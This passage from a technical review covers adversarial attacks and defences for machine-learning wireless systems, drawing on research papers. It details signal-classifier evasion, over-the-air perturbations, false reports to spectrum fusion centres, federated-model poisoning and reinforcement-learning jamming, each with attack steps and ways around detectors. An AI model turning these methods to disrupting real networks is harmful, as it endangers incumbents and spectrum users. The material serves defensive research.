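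A classifier with only two inputs, the I and Q values of a single sample, can illustrate the method. Suppose it calculates the score 3*I* + 4*Q* − 10 and returns "Wi-Fi" if the score is positive and "5G" if it is negative. A Wi-Fi signal at (2, 2) has a score of 4. The score falls fastest in the direction (−3, −4), by 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 4/5 = 0.8 units away. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is therefore (−0.48, −0.64), which has a power of 0.48² + 0.64² = 0.64. It moves the signal to (1.52, 1.36), where the score is zero, and any further push in the same direction changes the label to "5G". The signal's power is 8, which is 12.5 times that of the perturbation.

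A push of (0.64, −0.48), which has the same strength but is at a right angle to this one, leaves the score at 4. Most of the power in random noise lies in directions like this that don't change the score, and that share grows with the number of inputs. A classifier that reads 512 samples has 1,024 inputs, so on average about a thousandth of the noise power lies along the gradient. Real networks aren't this simple, but the example shows why a designed perturbation can succeed at a power where noise has little effect.

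### Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G in one band

In *Intelligent Jamming of Deep Neural Network Based Signal Classification for Shared Spectrum*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2021) attacked classifiers that distinguish Wi-Fi, LTE (4G) and 5G signals in unlicensed spectrum around 5 GHz. They simulated the signals in MATLAB on a 20 MHz channel, with each signal about 32 times as strong as the noise, and cut them into 15,000 windows of 512 samples. Three recurrent networks, which process samples in order, were right about 91% of the time. A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns, reached 97%.

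These clean scores may overstate accuracy. Successive windows started only one sample apart, so if the group split them randomly between training and testing, many test windows would have been nearly identical to training windows. The group says such classifiers could be used to distinguish LTE from radar in CBRS, but its experiments include no radar signals.

The attack, called the *fast gradient sign method*, raises or lowers each of the 1,024 input numbers by the same small amount, ε, depending on the sign of the gradient. In the two-input example, it would lower I and Q by 0.57 each, for a power of 0.65, only slightly more than the minimum of 0.64.

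An attacker with full knowledge of one recurrent network, including its training data, reduced its accuracy to 8.3% at ε = 0.3, where the signal was about seven times as strong as the perturbation. Random guessing among the three labels would give 33%. The network labelled 92% of LTE signals "5G" and misclassified every Wi-Fi signal.

A longer study, *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024), compares this method with others. One, DeepFool, takes repeated steps towards the nearest decision boundary and stops when the label changes. The table gives results for a recurrent network and an attacker with full knowledge.

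| Attack | Signal power ÷ perturbation power | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 91% |
| Gradient sign, ε = 0.05 | 259 | 62.03% |
| Gradient sign, ε = 0.10 | 65 | 44.49% |
| Gradient sign, ε = 0.15 | 29 | 28.74% |
| Gradient sign, ε = 0.20 | 16 | 12.82% |
| Gradient sign, ε = 0.25 | 10 | 10.97% |
| DeepFool | 16 | 8.13% |

At ε = 0.10, the perturbation had about half the power of the noise already in the signal, yet it halved the accuracy. Zhang and colleagues consider a perturbation hidden if the signal is more than ten times as strong, a limit they take from one published interference detector. All the attacks in the table meet this limit, though the one at ε = 0.25 barely does.

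The attack did less damage when the attacker knew less about the target. At ε = 0.20, the target's accuracy was 19.69% when the surrogate had the same design but a different random starting point for training. It was around 35% when the surrogate's layers differed in size or number, and 48.35% when the attacker used a convolutional network against a recurrent one. An inexact surrogate weakened DeepFool more, probably because DeepFool aims for the nearest boundary and the surrogate's boundaries are in slightly different places. When only the random starting point differed, DeepFool left accuracy at 38.42%.

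In another test, the attack still worked well when the attacker trained the surrogate on its own recordings instead of the target's, but the two sets of recordings differed only in their noise. Neither study simulated fading, and the 2021 paper assumes the attacker is so close to the receiver that the perturbation arrives unchanged.

Timing was a bigger difficulty, because a perturbation that arrived even one sample late was much less effective. If the receiver takes 20 million samples a second, as a 20 MHz channel would suggest, one sample lasts 50 nanoseconds, in which a radio wave travels 15 metres. The attacker would need to account for path lengths to within about that distance, and would also need to receive the signal before calculating a perturbation to fit it. Late perturbations still harmed the classifier of Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G more than equally strong noise did. In a separate test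 with a modulation classifier, a weak perturbation more than ten samples late was no more effective than noise.

Zhang and colleagues tried to protect the modulation classifier with adversarial training, which adds perturbed signals to the training data. This helped most when the training perturbations were about as strong as the attacker's, so they trained several classifiers for different strengths and another network to estimate the strength and choose among them. The estimator identified the correct one of four strengths 72% of the time. The defence raised accuracy under the strongest gradient-sign attack from about 10% to 60%, but it improved accuracy against DeepFool by only 8%. When the group trained it on DeepFool perturbations, accuracy against that attack reached 57% for strong signals. A defender would therefore need a fair idea of the attacker's method.

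### What the channel does to a perturbation

In the two-input example, suppose the attacker's channel halves the perturbation's amplitude and rotates its phase by a quarter turn. The attacker sends (−0.48, −0.64), but the receiver gets (0.32, −0.24). This changes the score by 3 × 0.32 − 4 × 0.24 = 0, so the attack has no effect.

An attacker who knows the channel can rotate the perturbation the other way before sending it. It then arrives pointing in the right direction but at half the amplitude, so the score falls only from 4 to 2 and the label stays the same. To make up for this loss and reach the boundary, the attacker must double the transmitted amplitude, which takes four times the power.

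Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues first described such attacks in a 2020 conference paper, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*. Despite the title, both this paper and the longer version with the optimisation problem report simulations. The target in both is a classifier that identifies a signal's modulation. In the longer version, the classifier uses 128 samples of a signal to choose among 11 modulation types, and the group trained and tested it on a public collection of 220,000 signals. The attacker was ten units of distance away, and its channel included fading and obstacles.

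Kim and colleagues' curves show that a low-power attack designed without accounting for the channel left accuracy close to its level with no attack when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise. They then tried three ways of accounting for the channel. The first divides the perturbation by the channel's effect so that it arrives with exactly the intended shape. The second brings the arriving shape as close to the intended one as the power limit allows. The third corrects the phase but concentrates power on the samples that the channel carries best.

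Two samples can matter equally to the classifier while the channel passes the first at full amplitude and the second at a tenth. Division then has to send the second at ten times the amplitude of the first, which uses 99% of the power on the sample that barely gets through. Concentrating power puts 99% on the first sample instead, and for the same total power it pushes the signal about five times as far along the gradient. Concentrating power also did better than division in the simulation, and a version of it that accepted any wrong label was the strongest attack at most power levels.

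In practice, the attacker may know only the channel's statistics. It can then simulate many possible channels, calculate a perturbation for each and send the main pattern that those perturbations share. This makes the attack much weaker. Kim and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the channel exactly could do better with a *universal perturbation*, a single fixed waveform made from 40 previously recorded signals, than an attacker who knew the current signal but only the channel's statistics. When the attacker knew only the channel's statistics and its surrogate also had an extra layer, a universal perturbation did about as well at high power as an attack that ignored the channel.

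Even an exact channel measurement helps an attacker mislead only the receiver it describes. A perturbation designed for the first of two simulated receivers had no effect on the second, so misleading both at once required a waveform designed around both channels. An attacker might estimate the channel to a base station or phone from the signals that the device sends, but a sensor that only listens sends no signal to measure.

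The channel also affects the surrogate. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated this effect for spectrum sensing in *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*. A newcomer's classifier reads 16 samples and returns "signal" or "noise", and the attacker tries to cause a misdetection by making an active incumbent look like noise. This is harder than making noise look like a signal, because the attacker has to cancel part of the incumbent's signal.

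Kim and colleagues put the attacker at seven positions, each between 0.5 and 1.5 units from both the incumbent and the newcomer, which were one unit apart. The attacker knew its channel to the newcomer and, in the first tests, the exact signal the newcomer had received. The simulation also gave it correct labels for its training data. Even with this help, they conclude that surrogates trained through a different channel "severely limit" the attack. This suggests that the success of the Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G attacker that used its own recordings may depend heavily on the absence of fading.

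### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in any direction, so unlike adversarial training, it does not require a guess about the attack. Kim and colleagues tested it on their modulation classifier. During training, the defender adds several copies of each signal with random noise of standard deviation σ. With ten copies and σ at 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier was more accurate than the original at every perturbation strength tested. Raising σ to 0.01 helped against strong perturbations but made the classifier more vulnerable to weak ones. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the benefit to the extra training data, since the original data set was small for a network of that size.

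The defender can also add noise when the classifier is in use. In the published example, the classifier labels 20 noisy copies of the received signal and returns the most common label only if its majority is unlikely to be due to chance.

For one attacked signal, 14 copies got the correct label and 6 got the label the attacker wanted. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 11.5% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, so the classifier abstained. A split of 15 to 5 would have passed, because a fair coin gives one at least that uneven only 4.1% of the time. For another attacked signal, all 20 copies got the correct label.

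The guarantee comes from a theorem by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter. Suppose that a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would get the winning label. Then no perturbation shorter than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the winner. Length here means the square root of the received perturbation's power, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the lowest share *p* of a bell curve. If *p* is 84%, the radius *R* is about equal to σ, and if *p* is 99%, it is about 2.3σ. Increasing σ widens the radius for a given *p*, but it also makes signals harder to recognise, which lowers *p*.

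The defender must estimate *p* from the votes. Even from 20 votes out of 20, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* is at least 86%, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. With σ = 0.001, the guaranteed radius is then about 0.0011. Zhang and colleagues attacked the same type of classifier on the same public data. Their weakest perturbation changed each of 256 numbers by 0.00025, so its length was 0.00025 × √256 = 0.004. If the two groups used signals at the same scale, even this perturbation was almost four times as long as the guaranteed radius. The defence might still work against it, but is not guaranteed to.

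Strong interference is well outside such a radius, and a defender cannot make an attacker stay inside it. Zhang and colleagues say that guaranteed defences are of limited practical use in wireless systems because it is difficult to set a meaningful limit. The theorem also guarantees only that the classifier's answer won't change, so a signal that it would misjudge without an attack can stay misjudged.

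Abstaining can also help an attacker. In CBRS, the fail-safe rule would treat an abstention like a radar detection, so an attacker could push commercial users off the channel by splitting the vote, without producing a wrong label.

### Fingerprints, filters and reflecting panels

More recent work has used recorded signals and, in one case, a perturbation sent over the air. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied networks that recognise individual devices by the tiny distortions their hardware leaves in a signal. They recorded two groups of ten LoRa devices, which are low-power radios for sensors and similar equipment, from two metres away in an office, then added the perturbations in software.

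An attacker with full knowledge reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% by adding a perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's power. A more realistic attacker used one of two groups of devices to build a surrogate network of a different design, then attacked a network that recognised the other group. It prepared a single universal perturbation and began sending it only after using the first two of a packet's eight repeated opening symbols for timing. The perturbation had about a sixtieth of the signal's power and caused the network to misidentify 81.7% of packets, while noise of the same power had almost no effect.

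An attacker has plenty of time with LoRa, because at the settings used, one opening symbol lasts about a millisecond, twice as long as a whole 5G slot at 30 kHz spacing. Ma and colleagues also added the perturbation directly to the network's processed input, so it never passed through the kind of channel that weakened the attacks in the 2020 simulations.

A receiver's filter can also remove part of a perturbation. *Enhancing Communications Aware Evasion Attacks on RFML Spectrum Sensing Systems*, a Virginia Tech thesis, notes that an earlier attack left considerable energy outside the signal's frequencies, so filtering could make it ineffective. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, measured this effect using a public dataset of simulated signals with 26 modulation types. In their scenario, the transmitter perturbs its own signal to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper,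 so the signal and the perturbation share a channel.

Four existing methods fooled the eavesdropper's network 92–98% of the time with a perturbation at a hundredth of the signal's power. A filter reduced this to 41–45%, although it removed only about a quarter to a third of the perturbation's power relative to the signal. The lost frequencies evidently mattered more than the lost power alone. Wen and colleagues designed a method that applies the filter to the gradient at every step, which keeps the perturbation within the frequencies that the filter passes. Filtering reduced this method's success rate only from 92.84% to 90.17%, and the rate stayed near 90% with other filters. Filtering might also help a CBRS sensor less, because the sensor has to receive a wide range of frequencies to find radars.

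*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an over-the-air attack on off-the-shelf Wi-Fi devices. The attack targeted Wi-Fi sensing, which infers what people are doing from how their bodies alter the radio channel. Wi-Fi sensing doesn't identify signal types or determine whether a channel is free.

The attacker used a metasurface, a 36 by 25 centimetre panel of 256 small reflectors. Each reflector can reverse the phase of the wave it reflects or leave it unchanged. The panel only changes how existing Wi-Fi signals reflect and transmits no signal itself. Kortz and colleagues trained a network to predict the effect of each pattern of reflectors, then used the network's gradient to find a sequence of patterns that imitates a recorded event, such as a person waving.

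The victim's classifier distinguished five activities and was right 92.0% of the time on genuine recordings. With an eavesdropping antenna placed as a mirror image of the victim's, the attacker made the classifier report the activity the attacker chose in 58.0% of attempts, compared with 20% for guessing. When the attacker instead prepared everything on a replica of the set-up in another room, 34.0% of attempts succeeded. The classifier recognised only 46.7% of the attacker's genuine recordings from that replica, so much of the shortfall had causes other than the panel.

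Wi-Fi devices report channel measurements to each other without encryption. By listening to these reports, an attacker imitated a person breathing ten times a minute, and three published breathing monitors gave rates between 9.8 and 10.2 breaths per minute.

Randomised smoothing offers little protection against this kind of attack, because the attacker tries to reproduce the measurement of another event rather than slightly change a genuine one. A successful copy would deceive even a perfect classifier. But a panel that only reflects can't put radar pulses into a silent channel. It could at most change how strongly a real radar's signal reaches a sensor, which the experiment didn't test.

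The attacker also needs physical access to place the panel near the devices, and the prepared patterns can become useless if people or furniture move afterwards. In the laboratory, training the prediction network from scratch took about 30,000 measurements, which would take over an hour at 0.13 seconds each. After a small change to the layout, fewer than 1,000 new measurements were enough. Kortz and colleagues suggest encrypting the channel reports, comparing measurements across more antennas and frequencies, and hopping to frequencies where the panel doesn't work.

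## False reports in cooperative sensing

In *cooperative sensing*, sensors at different sites measure the same channel and report to a fusion centre, which combines their reports into one decision. This should make the network harder to deceive over the air, because in simulation a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver elsewhere. But an attacker who controls some of the sensors can send the fusion centre false reports without transmitting anything into the shared channel.

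Sensors cooperate mainly for reliability, not security. *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2015) explains that distance, obstacles or reflections can make a single sensor miss an active incumbent, but they rarely affect every site at once. Each sensor may send the fusion centre a one-bit answer, "idle" or "busy", or the signal strength it measured, which gives the centre more information.

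Their survey classifies false reporting as an insider attack, because the attacker has to own or take over devices whose reports the fusion centre accepts. Some attackers hide an active incumbent, while selfish ones report an idle channel as busy to keep it for themselves. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) adds a third group, sensors that unintentionally send wrong reports, whose errors make deliberate false reports harder to detect.

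### How many false reports change a decision

Suppose eleven sensors vote and the fusion centre follows the majority. An incumbent is transmitting, and eight sensors detect it but three behind buildings don't, so the vote is 8 to 3 for "busy". If an attacker controls three of the eight and has them report "idle", the vote becomes 6 to 5 for "idle". The attacker needs only three sensors because three honest ones already report "idle" by mistake.

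Making an idle channel look busy would take more false reports. If one honest sensor raises a false alarm, the attacker needs five false votes to reach the required six. Other voting rules change these numbers. If a single "busy" report closes the channel, one false report causes a false alarm, but hiding the incumbent requires control of all eight sensors that detect it. If the channel closes only when every sensor reports "busy", one false report can hide an incumbent that all the others detect.

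With enough attackers, the fusion centre can do no better than guess, however it combines the votes. Suppose each sensor detects an active incumbent 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and half of the sensors always report the opposite of what they find. On a busy channel, the share of "busy" reports is ½ × 90% + ½ × 10% = 50%. On an idle channel, it is ½ × 10% + ½ × 90%, which is also 50%, so the fusion centre can't use the reports to tell the two apart.

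Anand, Rawat and colleagues (2010), in *Collaborative spectrum sensing in the presence of byzantine attacks*, showed that beyond such a limit no scheme based on the sensors' reputations can help. The limit is half the sensors when all are equally accurate. Attackers who pool their readings need fewer sensors. If pooling always gave them the right answer, the limit in this example would fall to 44%.

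The attacker doesn't need to know much about the radio channel. In *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out the best attack on a fusion centre that receives one-bit reports from moving devices. This attack didn't require knowing how accurate each sensor was, and the damage depended mainly on the share of sensors the attacker controlled.

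Below the limit, a fusion centre can give less weight to sensors that often disagree with its final decision. Attackers can respond by lying only some of the time. The 2015 survey describes an attack in which they estimate how suspicious they look and report honestly until the suspicion fades. This attack requires knowing what every other sensor reported.

### Learning to predict the fusion centre

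*When Attackers Meet AI* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs less information. The attacker sees the genuine readings of the sensors it controls and the fusion centre's decision, which is broadcast so that devices know whether they may transmit. It doesn't know the other sensors' readings, the rule for combining readings or the defences in use. The broadcast decisions are more reliable labels than the ACKs in the 2019 poisoning experiment, but the attacker sees only part of the fusion centre's input.

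The attack is called Learning-Evaluation-Beating, after its three steps. In the learning step, six models of different types learn to predict the decision from the readings of the sensors the attacker controls. Using several models helps because the attacker doesn't know what kind of rule produces the decision. The models keep updating as new decisions arrive.

In the evaluation step, the attacker tracks how often each model is right. It attacks only when the best model's accuracy is above 85%, and it uses that model as the surrogate. Until then, the controlled sensors report what they actually sense, which also protects their reputation.

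In the beating step, the attacker looks for the smallest change to its sensors' readings that would reverse the surrogate's decision. Suppose the surrogate returns "busy" when the average of two controlled readings is above −80 dBm. Readings of −84 and −82 average −83, so raising each by slightly more than 3 dB changes the decision to "busy". For a more complicated surrogate, the attacker approximates the boundary between "idle" and "busy" as flat and searches along the line perpendicular to it, halving the search interval at each step. The attacker keeps every report between a set minimum and maximum so that none stands out. If no change within those limits works, it doesn't attack in that slot.

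Luo and colleagues tested the attack on recordings from 20 inexpensive TV receivers, 12 inside a campus building and 8 outside it. The receivers measured 22 TV channels for 100 hours, with one reading every 30 seconds. The fusion centre used a support vector machine together with one of eight published defences, all trained on the first five hours. Four defences look for statistical outliers, three use machine learning and one keeps trust scores. The surrogate's accuracy settled after about 500 slots, or a little over four hours.

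An attacker controlling 8 of the 20 sensors reversed the decision in 71–90% of its attempts, depending on the defence. It did not attack in every slot, so it reversed 45–80% of all decisions. Trust scores were the best defence, at 45%. Averaged over the eight defences, the attacker reversed 8% of decisions with two sensors, 19% with three and 72% with ten.

The attack's success also depended on sensor location. An attacker with five outdoor sensors reversed 43% of decisions, compared with 17% for one with five indoor sensors. The outdoor sensors probably received the TV signals more clearly, so the trained fusion centre relied on them more. The published figures don't separate false alarms from misdetections, so they don't show how much of the damage would fall on the incumbent.

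The surrogate made the attack more efficient but hardly more damaging. Against the support vector machine with no added defence, the learned attack reversed 85% of decisions, while an older attack, in which controlled sensors coordinate their false reports, reversed 84%. The learned attack succeeded in 95% of its attempts, compared with 84% for the older one. This comparison does not cover the eight defences, where having fewer failed attempts might matter more.

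Luo and colleagues note that simple majority voting might resist the attack better than a support vector machine, because an attacker with a minority of sensors would usually lose the vote. But they chose the support vector machine partly because majority voting performs worse in normal use.

### Capping the influence of a group

Many defences look for sensors whose readings are unusual or often disagree with the final decision, but honest readings also vary a lot. In a separate set of recordings, the distribution of signal strengths changed from one 20-hour period to the next. Sensors under an attacker's control can also pool their readings when they aren't attacking to correct one another's honest mistakes, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

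Luo and colleagues therefore proposed limiting how far any small group can sway the decision, whether or not it looks suspicious. They define a group's influence as the share of cases in which changing its reports alone could reverse the decision. For a group of *k* sensors out of *n*, the cap is

cap = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*₁(*k* − *n*/2))) − *c*₂*D*

The first part rises with the size of the group and reaches 50% when the group contains half of all sensors. The second part lowers the cap for groups whose readings have changed since training. For each sensor, the fusion centre finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the sensor's training readings and its recent ones. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and *D* is the sum of these gaps over the group.

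The fusion centre reduces the weight of any group of sensors that exceeds its cap. With 20 sensors, *c*₁ = 0.5 and no change in the readings, the cap is about 1% for one sensor, 5% for four and 27% for eight. If each of four sensors had a gap of 0.2, setting *c*₂ to 0.05 would lower their cap by four percentage points, to less than 1%. The paper is inconsistent about which constant is 0.5 and which is 0.05, but setting *c*₁ to 0.05 would give a single sensor a cap of 39%, which contradicts the aim of keeping the caps for small groups near zero.

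Twenty sensors can form more than a million groups, too many to check routinely. Checking only groups of up to four sensors reduces the number to 6,195, and including larger groups brought almost no further improvement.

The table shows the share of all decisions that the attack reversed, except in the first row, which shows the share of wrong decisions without an attack.

| Controlled sensors (of 20) | Trust scores only | Trust scores and influence cap |
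|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 21% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 34% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 45% | 9.5% |

The cap removed more than three quarters of the damage at every setting. Without an attack, it raised wrong decisions from 2 to 8 in 1,000 slots, or from about 6 to 23 a day at one decision every 30 seconds. As the only defence against eight attacker-controlled sensors, it reduced the share of decisions reversed from 85% to 27%, while four other defences left between 31% and 38% reversed. The cap works much better alongside trust scores than alone.

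The cap doesn't distinguish a dishonest sensor from an honest one whose surroundings have changed. It could also cause a misdetection if only one or two sensors were close enough to receive the incumbent, because it limits their influence even when their reports are correct. TV transmitters are powerful and stay in one place, so the campus recordings may not show how serious this problem could be.

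### Reports too close to the boundary

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), three of whom helped develop the learned attack, criticised the influence cap for the computation it requires and its effect on sensing performance. In *Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics*, they instead tried to detect the attack by how close reports lie to the fusion centre's boundary between "idle" and "busy". The attack makes the smallest change that works, so an altered report lands just past the boundary, while genuine readings are usually further away.

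To measure the distance to the decision boundary, their detector shifts all 20 readings in a fixed direction until the decision changes, then repeatedly halves the interval to locate the boundary. The direction comes from the theoretically best test for power readings, which has a flat boundary. Each step took 54–64% less time than in three standard methods that calculate gradients. The beating step of the attack uses nearly the same search.

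Honest readings sometimes fall near the boundary too, so the detector judges them in groups of 25 slots. It finds the largest gap, *d*, between the cumulative distribution of the group's distances and that of the training distances. The probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is roughly

*P* = 2e^(−2*d*²*ab*/(*a* + *b*))

where *a* is the number of training distances and *b* is the number in the group. The detector raises an alarm if *P* is below 1%. With 20,000 training distances and a group of 25, this requires a gap of about 0.33.

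Zhao and colleagues tested the detector on TV recordings from 20 places on a campus. Their fusion centre was a neural network that made the right decision 99.94% of the time. When an attacker controlled seven sensors and altered their reports in every slot, the detector caught 99.3% of the attacked groups in one test and 97.4% in another. It raised a false alarm for 0.69% of groups without an attack, which would be slightly less than one a day with 30-second slots. When the attacker controlled only three sensors, the detection rate fell to 80%.

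An attacker can avoid detection by attacking less often. When it altered 30% of slots, the detector caught only 4.7% of groups. Changing 30% of the distances can shift the cumulative distribution by at most 0.30, so the gap stays below the 0.33 needed for detection unless random variation widens it. With groups of 200 slots, a gap of about 0.12 is enough, and detection rose to 96%, but collecting that many slots takes 100 minutes. When the attacker altered only 10% of slots, the detection rate was 1.5% even with groups of 200.

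Zhao and colleagues consider such rare attacks unlikely to substantially affect the fusion centre's decisions. Their standard attack succeeded in 42% of attempts, so using it in a tenth of slots would reverse about 4% of decisions, equivalent to about an hour a day. A newcomer could probably tolerate losing the channel for that long, but an hour of interference a day could be serious for an incumbent.

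An attacker who knows about the detector could also try to make the distances look normal. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is generally infeasible, because placing a report at a chosen distance requires knowing the fusion centre's internal weights and the other sensors' readings. An attacker without that information can't control each distance exactly, but the test only checks whether the distances look normal as a group. The attacker might pass it by aiming well past its surrogate's boundary and varying how far. Larger changes would be easier for outlier defences to detect, and an attacker with only a few sensors might not be able to push the result far enough. Zhao and colleagues did not test this kind of attacker.

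### Poisoning a jointly trained model

A false report affects one decision, but when sensors train a model together, a compromised device can affect every later decision by every device that uses the model. In federated learning, the server receives only each device's parameters, so it can't check the data used to train them.

Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues simulated this attack with 100 devices in *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks*. The fusion centre picks ten devices at random for each round of training and averages their updates. If 30 of the 100 are malicious, a round includes three on average, but about 4% of rounds include six or more by chance. Defences that take the median of the updates or discard the extremes rely on an honest majority, so they failed in rounds without one, and the shared model became much less accurate.

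SSVax, the defence Pham and colleagues propose, doesn't need an honest majority. The fusion centre deliberately trains poisoned models on 200 trusted, labelled samples and rejects updates that resemble them. When 70% of the devices gave every channel the same label regardless of its true state, SSVax rejected every malicious update and no honest ones.

It did much worse when the attackers falsified labels for only a few of the 16 channels, because their updates then closely resembled honest ones. The table shows the share of malicious updates that it missed.

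| Channels attacked | 10% of devices malicious | 30% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 of 16 | 24% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 of 16 | 45% | 77% | 89% |
| 1 of 16 | 43% | 99% | 99% |

A selfish attacker would probably want only one or two channels, so the defence is weakest against a likely kind of attack. Pham and colleagues improved it by testing each updated model on the trusted samples and comparing its accuracy channel by channel. When two channels were attacked, this version caught every malicious update after about 50 of the 100 training rounds. It still needs trusted labels, and the fusion centre has to guess what kind of poisoning to imitate.

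Networks without a central server are vulnerable too. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) considers vehicles that exchange models directly with their neighbours. False labels on some vehicles gradually corrupted the models of others several links away.

The federated radar detector that Khan and colleagues proposed for CBRS averages updates from only five ESC sensors, and they didn't test it against poisoned updates. Each sensor reports how many recordings it trained on, and the server weights its update by that number. If all five sensors trained on 4,500 recordings but a compromised one reported 18,000, its update would get half of the total weight instead of a fifth. The small part of each network that stays on its own sensor might limit the damage, but their experiments don't show by how much.

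## Jamming channel access learned by reinforcement

An attacker has to control one of the contributing devices to poison a jointly trained model. A transmitter that learns from its own successes and failures is easier to attack, because anyone who jams its transmissions also changes what it learns. This training by trial and reward, called *reinforcement learning*, suits the task of choosing among several channels, which the slot model does not cover.

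### State, action and reward

*Deep Learning based Wireless Resource Allocation with Application to Vehicular Networks* (2019) describes the task in its simplest form. In each slot, every channel is either good or bad, and a transmission succeeds only on a good one. Conditions change in a pattern the user doesn't know. In a shared band, a channel might be bad because the incumbent is using it.

The *state* is the information the user has when it chooses, the *action* is its choice, and the *reward* is a number it receives afterwards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

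*Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) simulates a user with 16 channels, two of which are good in any slot. The good pair moves to the next position with 95% probability and otherwise stays put. The user picks one channel per slot and receives a reward of +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. Its state records the last 16 slots, with the reward entered for the channel it tried in each slot and zeros for the other 15. One neural network, the actor, scores the channels. Another, the critic, predicts future reward, and its prediction errors help train both networks.

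After 500,000 slots of training, the user picked a good channel about 95% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. When it chose channels at random in a tenth of its slots, its accuracy stayed above 85%. These random choices reduce accuracy somewhat but help the user adapt when the channels change.

A jammed transmission looks to the user like a bad channel, so it earns a reward of −1 even if the channel was good. Suppose a much simpler user keeps one estimate, *V*, of each channel's average reward, and updates it after each try:

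*V* ← *V* + 0.1 × (*r* − *V*)

Channel A is good 95% of the time, so its estimate is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Channel B is good half the time, so its estimate is 0. If an attacker jams every transmission on A, seven failures in a row lower A's estimate to −0.09, and the user switches to B. The user keeps avoiding A after the jamming stops, because it gets no new evidence about a channel it doesn't use. If it tries one of 16 channels at random in a tenth of its slots, it returns to A about once every 160 slots.

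The attacker who poisoned the sensing classifier in 2019 had to work out when its target retrained, but a user that learns continuously has no retraining schedule, since any failure can change its policy.

### A jammer that predicts the user

The attacker of Wang and colleagues is another actor-critic agent. It can jam one channel per slot and knows neither the channel pattern nor the user's policy. Both sides choose at the start of the slot without seeing the other's choice, so the attacker has to predict where the user will go. It observes only the channel it selects, but the study assumes that it can learn from ACKs or signal measurements whether the user was there and whether the transmission succeeded. Its rewards favour meeting the user on a good channel:

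| Attacker's channel | User on a good channel | User on a bad channel |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the user's | +1 | +0.5 |
| Different from the user's | −1 | −0.5 |

The attacker first listened for 200,000 slots without jamming. When it began jamming, the accuracy of the user that made random trials fell from over 85% to an average of 14%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was 20% or lower about four fifths of the time. However, the attacker could block only one channel at a time, so at least one good channel was always free.

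When a limited energy budget let the attacker jam at most 30% of slots, the user's accuracy still fell to 34.6%. Blocking 30% of slots can directly reduce success by at most 30 percentage points, which would have left accuracy above 55%. The remaining loss of about 20 points must have come from the user choosing worse channels because the jamming had misled its learning.

Those choices could also harm an incumbent. In the same test, the user must have picked a bad channel in at least 35% of slots, compared with less than 15% before the attack. If those channels were bad because an incumbent was using them, and the user didn't listen before transmitting, the jammer would have caused many more collisions between them. CBRS rules allow little trial and error of this kind, because a base station may use only the frequencies its SAS has granted.

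### Why the jammer has to pause

When continuous jamming breaks down the user's policy, the user starts trying channels that are mostly bad. Continuing to learn from these choices would teach the attacker to imitate a failing policy, so the attacker stops updating its model when the user's accuracy drops below 30%, but continues to jam.

After a while, the user begins to find a new policy that avoids the jammer. The attacker then stops jamming, so the user's old choices succeed again and the user tends to return to them. The attacker needs this recovery because it can already predict the old policy. It reloads its original model, listens for 200 slots to update it, and starts jamming again. Each cycle lasts at most about 2,000 slots, which is meant to be too short for the user to settle on a new policy.

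### Making the user harder to predict

Wang and colleagues tested three defences against an attacker with no energy limit. All three are meant to prevent the attacker from learning a stable pattern.

In one defence, the user ranks the channels as before but picks from the ranking at random, with set probabilities, instead of always taking the top one. It adjusts these probabilities according to its recent accuracy, using a method from industrial control. It favours the top-ranked channels when accuracy is low and picks more of the lower-ranked ones when accuracy is unusually high, because the attacker may have stopped jamming to listen. Like the deliberate wrong decisions in the 2019 defence, the lower-ranked choices sacrifice some of the user's own transmissions to mislead the attacker.

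Another defence trains two policies to move between channels in different ways. Wang and colleagues counted how often each policy moved from one channel to another, then trained the two to share as few of these moves as possible. One policy mostly moves between neighbouring channels, and the other mostly between non-neighbouring ones. The training also encourages both policies to use the same set of channels, because if each had its own set, the attacker could learn a single combined pattern that worked against both. The user checks its accuracy every 2,000 slots and switches policies if accuracy has fallen below a threshold such as 40%.

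In the third defence, the user trains a model that imitates the attacker, which it can do because it has access to the history the attacker learns from. When the model predicts that the attacker will jam the user's preferred channel, the user picks a channel from its ranking at random. Otherwise it uses its preferred channel.

| Defence | What it requires | User's accuracy under attack |
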